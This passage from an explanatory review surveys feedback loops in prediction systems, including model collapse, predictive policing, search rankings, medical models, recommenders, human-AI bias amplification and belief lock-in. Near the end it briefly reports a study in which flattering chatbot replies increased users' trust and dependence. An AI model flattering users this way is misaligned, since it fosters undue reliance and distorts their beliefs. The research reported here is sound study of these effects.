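outcome = signal + k × old prediction,

where k is the strength of the feedback. Developers then fit a new prediction to the outcome, with a penalty of d times the square of the prediction. This penalty is a form of *regularisation*, a standard technique that discourages extreme predictions. The best new prediction is

new prediction = (signal + k × old prediction) / (1 + d).

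With a signal of 10 and a first prediction of 0, the results depend on k and d:

| Feedback k | Regularisation d | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5 | Approach 20 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5 | Grow without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0, 5, 8.75, 11.56 | Approach 20 |

Each retraining multiplies the predictions' distance from the resting point by k/(1 + d), so they settle only if k lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from fitting quirks of its training data. Here it also dampens the feedback, and a large enough d makes the predictions settle however strong the feedback is.

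With k = 0.5, a prediction of 20 leads to an outcome of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the prediction is a fixed point. With k = 1.5, the same prediction leads to an outcome of 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40, twice the prediction. The only prediction that would come true with k = 1.5 is −20, but watch time cannot be negative.

Hardt therefore claims only that retraining recovers the signal's direction, meaning the relative sizes of the signals for different items. If one video has a signal of 10 and another has 5, the predictions in the last row of the table settle at 20 and 10, which are too high but in the right order. If a platform needs only a ranking, it can rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction however strong the positive feedback is, provided the first model does not point exactly opposite to the signal. Recovery is slower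 when feedback is stronger. When feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, his bound on the error shrinks by a tenth per round, so the bound takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

Developers can also work out k from two retraining steps. Each change in the prediction is k/(1 + d) times the change before it. In the last row of the table, the prediction rises by 5 and then by 3.75, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying this by 1 + d = 2 gives k = 1.5. The update rule then gives the signal as 2 × 5 − 1.5 × 0 = 10.

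The airline could have solved its problem with the same calculation. Its first three forecasts were 40, 21.5 and 15.9, and the second fall was 0.31 times the first. That ratio is the number of full-fare sales it loses for each discount seat. The airline could also measure this by closing the discount at random, but if demand had not changed between flights, it could already calculate the figure from its records.

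This proviso matters because a change in the signal can distort the estimate of k. Suppose k is 0.5 and d is 0, but the signal rises from 10 to 12 between the first and second retraining. The predictions are 0, 10 and 17, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for k. Developers who trusted that estimate would expect the predictions to settle at 33.3, but they would approach 24. Hardt accepts that two steps are not enough to identify k if the signal or the feedback varies over time.

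The ranking is also reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose d is 1, and one video has a signal of 10 and feedback of 0.5, while a weaker video has a signal of 5 but feedback of 1.5, perhaps because its thumbnail benefits more from a prominent position. Hardt's formula for varying feedback gives 10/(1 + 1 − 0.5) = 6.7 for the better video and 5/(1 + 1 − 1.5) = 10 for the weaker one, so retraining settles on a ranking that wrongly puts the weaker video first. In Hardt's own illustration, clicks depend 90% on display and 10% on quality, and the platform still settles on quality, but this result assumes that display affects every item equally.

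The stable signal is whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and it does not have to be something good. An existing taste for sensational videos would count as much as quality. For the airline, the signal is 9.2 full-fare sales, the number it would make if it protected no seats. From there, retraining leads the airline to a forecast of 13.3 and a loss of revenue.

### Models trained on their own output

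A language model's output can end up on the web, either directly or when people repeat what a chatbot told them, and developers collect it there to train later models. *Model collapse* is a progressive decline in models trained on data that earlier models generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

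Rare cases can vanish by chance even if each model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain word, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences generated by the previous model. The chance that none of the first 1,000 sentences contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model trained on sentences without the word cannot produce it, so the word is also missing from the training data of every later model. Imperfect learning adds further errors.

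Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on wikitext2, a standard collection of text, had it write continuations of passages from it, trained the next version on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on the real text rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later generations wrote more text that was highly likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

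Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most such studies replace old data with new, whereas developers tend to accumulate data. They trained series of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when they replaced the previous data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data.

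Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which the data set grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which suggests that the original stories were the main protection. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tests whether a series of models keeps its starting data, not human writing.

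Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved why the methods differ for a simple linear model. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², so the total stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. For image generators trained on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

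Hardt treats real data as the stable signal and generated data as the feedback. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh and real and the latest model generates the rest, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round, reaching a tenth of its starting value after about 22 rounds. The distance still approaches zero if the fresh share falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. But if developers keep all the old data and only 10% of what they add each round is real, the distance shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1) after t rounds. Reducing it to a tenth would then take on the order of ten billion rounds.

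This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who started with the data they wanted to preserve. Accumulating data protects a good starting collection but makes a bad one very slow to correct. Hardt's calculation also assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, so it leaves out the chance losses that cause collapse in the rare-word example. Under his assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would never change.

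More recent work is less reassuring about how much real data is enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which turn random noise into data step by step, stay stable when 90% of each round's data is fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that cutting short the mathematical process behind these models is enough to make successive models drift, even with fresh data in every round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes a result by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

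Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays bounded over many generations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies a stricter test, which is whether a model does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A model could have bounded error and still stop improving, because a consistent flaw in a fixed share of the data does not average out as more data are added.

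Training on generated data does not always reduce quality. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a more structured data set, although the networks it studies are much simpler than language models. Developers can also filter generated data before training on it, or mix in human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of human data are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

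## How strongly do scoring, ranking and search systems change what they predict?

Whether retraining settles on a stable model depends on how strongly the model changes its data, and the theory takes that strength as given. The best measurements come from web search, where moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by about 44%. For policing and medicine, the main results are proofs and simulations, which show that a harmful loop can arise but not how often it does. Few field studies of recommendation systems can show whether people's tastes changed.

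### Policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) divides these records into incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover incidents only where the software has sent them, so its choices determine part of its later data.

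Their model is an urn of red and black balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to A if the ball is red or to B if it is black. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

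If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either district, the patrols should be split evenly. Instead, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52.4% of patrols in proportion to crime, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share approaches 100%.

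Crime never changes in this model. The feedback loop operates only through the records, which eventually contain almost nothing about district A. The model leaves out any deterrent effect that real patrols might have.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the paper's equation gives B 53.6% of patrols, close to the right share. But this assumes residents report crime at its true rate in both districts. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

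Their correction discards a larger share of the incidents discovered in the district that officers visit more. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discovers crime on 10% of days in each. The records then contain 90 crimes from A and 10 from B. The department keeps each record from A with 10% probability, which is B's share of the visits, and each record from B with 90% probability, which is A's share. On average that leaves nine records from each district, which matches the equal crime rates.

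Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations of drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one district and 7 in another, although estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. When the urn model used only discovered incidents, it eventually sent every patrol to the first district. With the correction, it sent about 61% there, in line with the estimates. They then applied the same correction to the data going into PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely and did not settle at the right split, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it.

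The paper's abstract describes predictive policing systems as "empirically shown" to be susceptible to runaway loops, but the evidence it cites is an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Neither team observed a police force following the software's advice. Their work shows that the design can keep sending patrols to the same district even when officers record crime without bias, but not that this has happened in a particular city. In practice, commanders may overrule the software, and residents' reports may carry more weight.

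### Web search

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced a measure of a platform's influence in *Performative Power* (2022). *Performative power* is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by switching from its current algorithm to one of a given set of alternatives:

PP = max over a of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|.

Here q is a participant or a search, z₀(q) is the outcome under the current algorithm, and zₐ(q) is the outcome under alternative a. Investigators have to choose the outcome and the alternatives, and a platform's performative power depends on both choices.

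Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a randomised field experiment to measure how strongly the order of search results affects what people click. They were following up a 2017 European Commission case that accused Google of demoting rival price-comparison sites while giving its own service a prominent box. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results before the page appeared. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and early testers gave no sign of noticing it. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. The researchers excluded data from each person's first four days, when volunteers might have been more conscious of taking part.

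People clicked on Google's first result 43% of the time when it stayed in place and 24% of the time when the extension swapped it with the second result. Google's performative power over clicks on that result is therefore at least 0.19. The true value could be higher because Google could make bigger changes than this swap, and because some people may have clicked on the result only after it moved down, which would partly offset the drop in the average.

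| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Move it down one place | 44% |
| Move it down two places | More than 50% |
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add a shopping box and adverts | 44% |
| Add both and move it down one place | 66% |

The last three rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The extension could hide boxes and adverts but not create them, so the researchers worked out the effect of adding them by comparing normal pages with pages where they were hidden.

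In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. The rankings were therefore close to performatively stable, and if a search engine learned only from clicks, the clicks would confirm almost any order. Quality still mattered, since Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than its second or third result did when the extension put them there.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they may not represent search users. But the Commission reported a similar loss of clicks in the UK when a result moved down two places. The experiment measured one-off choices, so it did not test whether people would lose trust in a search engine that kept showing them worse results. The Commission's experiment on Bing ended after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

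### Medicine

Doctors use prediction models to help decide whom to treat, and hospitals often judge these models by how well they separate patients who do well from those who do badly. The usual measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

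Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model's AUC can stay the same or rise after deployment even when the model harms patients. In their main example, a hospital tries to reduce overtreatment by giving radiotherapy only to the people with advanced cancer whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who benefit.

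Suppose the hospital used to give every patient radiotherapy. Six months later, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours were alive. The model learns to predict survival rates of 70% and 40%, and the hospital now treats only patients with a prediction above 50%. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore get no radiotherapy, and only 20 in 100 survive six months.

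| | Slow-growing: alive | Fast-growing: alive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: hospital treats everyone | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.65 |
| After: hospital treats only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

The model has caused 20 more deaths and its AUC has gone up, because the group it rated lower now does even worse.

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose a model rates 100 patients as high-risk and 100 as low-risk, and without treatment 30 of the high-risk group and 10 of the low-risk group would have heart attacks. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 12. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53, although the model has helped to prevent 18 heart attacks. A hospital that relied on AUC would withdraw this model and keep the harmful cancer model.

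Another common check is *calibration*, which means, for example, that 40% of the patients with a predicted survival chance of 40% really survive. The cancer model would fail this check because only 20% of them survive. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference, so any model that improves outcomes also fails the check. If the cancer model is retrained, it predicts 20% for the fast-growing group, the hospital still withholds radiotherapy, and 20% survive, which makes the model both calibrated and performatively stable.

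The proof covers a simple case with two groups of patients, one treatment, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In this case, someone who knows the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad can detect harm from the direction of the change in AUC. In the cancer example, the slow-growing group's treatment hasn't changed, so a wider gap must mean that the fast-growing group is doing worse. The paper also simulates moderate treatment effects, and in some harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. It uses no patient data, so its results do not show how many hospital models cause such harm.

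*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance. The excluded patients die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for patients like them. If the machine later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it.

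*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which is similar to Ensign and colleagues' filter. This would stop the prediction from falling, but it would not solve the problem in the cancer example. The model would still predict 40% for the fast-growing group, and the hospital would still withhold treatment. The hospital needs two predictions for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without. For fast-growing tumours, these would be 40% and 20%. Both would be 70% for slow-growing tumours if radiotherapy has no effect on them.

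### Recommendation

It is harder to tell whether recommendation systems change people's tastes. If someone watches more celebrity videos this month than last, the system may have created a new interest or responded to one they already had, and the viewing records could look the same in both cases.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large randomised field experiment on a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Among users who got the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

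Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed those users celebrity videos, it collected little evidence of its error. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. On this reading, the recommender had the same problem as the airline that never flew without discount seats, and the campaign acted as an accidental experiment.

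The random assignment makes it clear that the campaign increased use, but the explanation is less certain. The platform's logs show that the mix of videos changed afterwards, as the explanation predicts, but a week of celebrity videos could also have created a new taste that the recommender then served. Preventing the recommender from learning from the campaign for a random half of these users would help separate the two explanations.

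Experiments on political views have found smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), cited in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), reports experiments on YouTube recommendations that found the limited effects described in its title. This counts against the idea that a brief run of one-sided recommendations makes people much more extreme, but years of exposure could have a different effect.

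Audits use automated accounts, so they can show what a platform recommends but not how people respond. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), researchers trained bots on Democratic, Republican or neutral videos and then recorded what TikTok showed them. The bots watched about 284,000 recommended videos in 323 runs over 27 weeks. The study found a partisan skew in what TikTok recommended, but it could not test whether those videos changed people's political views.

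Audits of YouTube have produced conflicting findings even about what it recommends. According to *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), some earlier audits found that recommendations pull users away from extreme content, while others found that they match partisan users' existing leanings. Most such audits vary only an account's watch history, although YouTube may also use data about other websites the user has visited.

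Findings also conflict on whether recommenders increase variety, as *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes in its review of online experiments. They conflict partly because studies measure different things. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes evidence that recommenders can broaden what each person tries while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. Suppose ten people each listen to a different obscure song, and a recommender then adds the same two hits to everyone's list. If everyone plays each song on their list once, each person hears three songs instead of one, but the two hits account for 20 of the 30 plays.

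Simulations can follow a loop for much longer than most experiments, but their results depend on how the simulated users behave. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. People are also known to like what they see often, but a language model may have learned that tendency from its training text, so the result is weak evidence about real viewers. None of these studies tests whether a recommender rewarded for shifting preferences would learn to shift them.

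### Reach, reliance and alternatives

A system's total influence depends partly on how many decisions pass through it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive when the site is one of the top two results. They assume that the site would lose an average of 53% of these clicks if Google rearranged the results, which is less than the 66% they measured for the first result. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 = 30% of the site's traffic. If only 20% of the site's visitors came from Google, the same rearrangement would redirect 7%. YouTube's chief product officer has said that 70% of viewing on YouTube comes through recommendations.

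A system that reaches many people has little effect unless they act on its output. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prediction fulfils itself only if someone finds it credible enough to use, the outcome is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome then occurs. A rain forecast fails the second condition because it does not affect the weather, however many people believe it. In the search experiment, position mattered more for searches with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that these results are closer in quality, which would make people rely more on the ranking, but they did not test this.

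The loop weakens when some of the data or decisions don't depend on the system. In the urn model, residents' reports cut district B's share of patrols from 100% to 53.6%. In the cancer example, doctors can overrule the model. If they still gave radiotherapy to half the patients with fast-growing tumours, chosen at random, about 30 would survive instead of 20. The hospital could also compare the two groups, and would see that 40% survived with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

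## What feedback loops form between chatbots and the people who use them?

A chatbot can pass on its own wording and judgements because it writes the answer itself, whereas a search engine changes which pages people read. Developers train later chatbots partly on what people write and on which replies they prefer, so if a chatbot changes how its users write or think, those changes can reach later chatbots. Experiments have measured how people's judgements shape a model and how a model's output shapes people. There is much less evidence that people influenced by one model go on to change the next.

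### A small bias that grows between people and a model

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report experiments with 1,401 participants in total. The main experiment began with 50 people judging whether the average expression in a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. Each person saw 100 groups, for half a second each. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

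The researchers then used these 5,000 judgements to train a neural network that classifies images. The network answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups of faces, although half of them were again sad. It amplified the bias because the judgements were noisy. When a picture gives little information about which label it will get, a model makes the fewest errors by guessing the more common label. If labels are random and 53% are "more sad", always answering "more sad" is right 53% of the time, and no other rule does better on average. A network trained on such labels gave that answer every time. When the labels were correct apart from a 3% tilt towards "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3%.

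Next, 50 new people judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The researchers measured the first answer, which participants gave before they could copy the network. Before working with the network, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% while they worked with it, and to 61.4% by the last of six blocks. The average rise was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as large.

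Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people instead of the network. People who had studied the first group's answers then answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, so they passed on the bias without amplifying it much. In another version, the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, and in a third, that a person's answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers |
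|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Both the network's stronger bias and the label "AI" therefore contributed. The label mattered most when participants decided whether to change their answer. They changed it in about 32% of disagreements with a supposed AI, whether the answers came from the network or from people. When they believed they were disagreeing with a person, they changed it in 17% of cases if the answers came from the network and 11% if the answers came from people.

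The same influence can improve judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong.

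A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and they chose white men 32% of the time before seeing some of these images and 38% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

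These experiments measure how people influence a model and how the model influences new people. Nobody trained a second network on the new people's judgements, so the experiments don't show the bias growing round after round. They also didn't test whether the bias lasts. The first 50 participants, who worked alone, partly corrected themselves, answering "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% afterwards.

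### ChatGPT's words in everyday speech

Chatbots also influence which words people use. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both. But a speaker may read from notes that a chatbot has edited, so a talk is weak evidence that the speaker's own vocabulary has changed.

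In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked to podcasts for unscripted speech. The current version of their study covers 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours, up to April 2026. To identify words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, they compared human texts with versions edited by GPT models. They then estimated how often podcasters would have used each word without ChatGPT. For "delve", they based the estimate on a blend of other words whose use had followed the same path before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

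Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this estimate (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts had no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, before ChatGPT could have had an effect, they found no comparable rise.

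An experiment with 496 people supports the causal claim. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that followed hidden instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers chose the words at random, so the participants' earlier habits cannot explain the difference. The test took place in one session, so it cannot show how long the habit lasts.

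Such a loop can also correct itself, as it later did with "delve". The word's use in podcasts fell from mid-2024, and in a sample of all kinds of podcast it ended up 35% below the level expected without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI. OpenAI's later models now use it less than human writers do. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed popular.

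Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor against model collapse. The earlier calculations about fresh human data did assume that the data do not depend on the model. But a few rare words becoming about 50% more common is a small change in human language, and nobody has measured its effect on a later model. The study also covers only English-language podcasts, whose hosts and guests may use chatbots more than most people.

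### How much of the web AI has written

Text that people publish with a chatbot's help can return to developers more directly, as training data. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages through software that detects AI-written text. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. In early 2026, the software flagged 9% of .com pages but about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

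The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. A snapshot of 10,000 pages therefore contains at most about 1,500 dated pages, and these may not be typical of new pages.

Detection is imperfect. The software flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. Pew Research Center checked it against a stronger commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 90%. Pew's score for agreement beyond chance was 0.61 out of 1. The software is good enough to follow a trend but not to judge a single page. The same company, Pangram, makes both detectors, so they may share some errors.

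*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The study sampled a different archive from Pew's but also used a Pangram detector. Pew's figure is 35% too, but the match is partly a coincidence. The study measured sites as they first appeared, whereas Pew's figure covers everything dated since late 2022, including pages from months when few people used chatbots.

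Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become more uniform. AI-written sites were about a third more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, although both groups varied widely. In months with more AI text, the whole sample was more alike in meaning and more cheerful. They found no significant change in factual errors or writing style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed tended to agree that individual styles were disappearing. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed small changes, and anything else that changed steadily over those years might explain the changes they found. Neither web study measures how much AI-written text developers keep when they filter their training data.

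### An AI that summarises beliefs it has influenced

Since nobody has followed the whole loop in practice, economists have modelled it. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) imagine a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person starts with one independent and equally reliable estimate, so the best the group can do is to take the average of them all. Instead, people repeatedly average the current beliefs of those they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's beliefs and publishes a summary, which people also take into account:

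pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼpⱼ(t) + βᵢ × a(t)

a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ(t)

Here pᵢ is person i's belief and a is the AI's answer. Tᵢⱼ is how much attention person i gives person j, and βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the training data. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its old answer that the AI keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast updating. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the *learning gap* is the distance between that belief and the average of the original estimates.

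Suppose one community has 20 people whose estimates average 90, and another has 10 people whose estimates average 60. The right answer is the average of all 30 estimates, which is 80. People are ten times as likely to listen to each member of their own community as to each outsider, so members of the large community give 95% of their attention to one another, and members of the small one give 83%. Without an AI, the group settles on 83.3, because the large community's view counts for too much.

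Now add an AI that weights the two communities by their size. The paper's formula gives these results:

| Reliance on the AI | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both communities | 81.6 | 80.6 |
| 5% in the large one, 80% in the small one | 85.5 | 82.8 |

When both communities rely on the AI equally, the AI brings the group closer to 80, whether it is fast or slow. When mainly the small community relies on it, a fast AI makes the group's answer worse than having no AI. The small community takes most of its beliefs from the AI, which quickly picks up the large community's view, so the small community's information is lost before it can influence anyone. A slow AI still reflects its first training round, when it averaged everyone's original estimates.

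Nobody choosing the training weights knows exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for weights that would reduce the learning gap across a range of such conditions. They prove that a range of weights does this if ρ is above a critical value. Below that value, at most a few isolated values of the weights could work. A fast AI can still help in a particular society, as it does in the example when reliance is equal, but its designers cannot choose weights that are safe for all the societies they might face.

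The makeup of the training data also matters. When reliance is equal, an AI always widens the gap if the large community's share of the data exceeds a limit (80% in this example). Giving the small community extra weight does not reliably solve the problem. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but makes the problem worse when segregation is very low or very high.

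The paper also compares one global AI with several local ones. Suppose two communities each have first-hand knowledge of a different topic, such as their own hospitals or job market. A local AI trains only on the beliefs of the community that knows its topic, and that community relies on it most. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local AIs reduce the learning gap on both topics, and that replacing them with a global AI makes learning worse on at least one. If a global AI takes 70% of its data from the first community, it suits that community's topic, but 70% of its data on the second topic comes from people with no first-hand knowledge of it.

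This result assumes that the global AI uses the same training weights for every topic. A single system that gave more weight to local doctors on hospitals and to local employers on jobs would avoid the conflict. The model also leaves out new evidence, since everyone receives one estimate at the start and nobody checks the result. This omission favours slow updating, which would be a disadvantage if the facts were changing. All the links in this loop are assumptions, and Acemoglu and colleagues call for experiments to test whether changing the weights has these effects.

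### Confidence that feeds on itself

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback loops between chatbots and their users could fix a population on false beliefs that later evidence cannot shift. In the paper's model, people receive a new measurement of an unknown quantity in every round. They also consult an AI that has learned from all of them. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on that person's own earlier belief, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once.

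Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Among N − 1 people and one AI, the group locks in to a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to real knowledge at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early measurements therefore outweigh everything people learn later. If the factor is 1 or less, beliefs converge on the truth. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to cause lock-in.

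If trust in each person stayed fixed, adding people would make the condition easier to meet because the left-hand side would grow. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this trust tends to shrink as a group gets larger. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the left-hand side would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's stated belief more than their own. Some chatbots may encourage such trust. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering replies increased users' trust and dependence.

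Qiu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and another copy played an expert who summarised those opinions and reported back. On one topic, the opinions began in two opposed clusters, and after 200 rounds they had nearly all converged. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the result does not show how much real people would defer to an expert.

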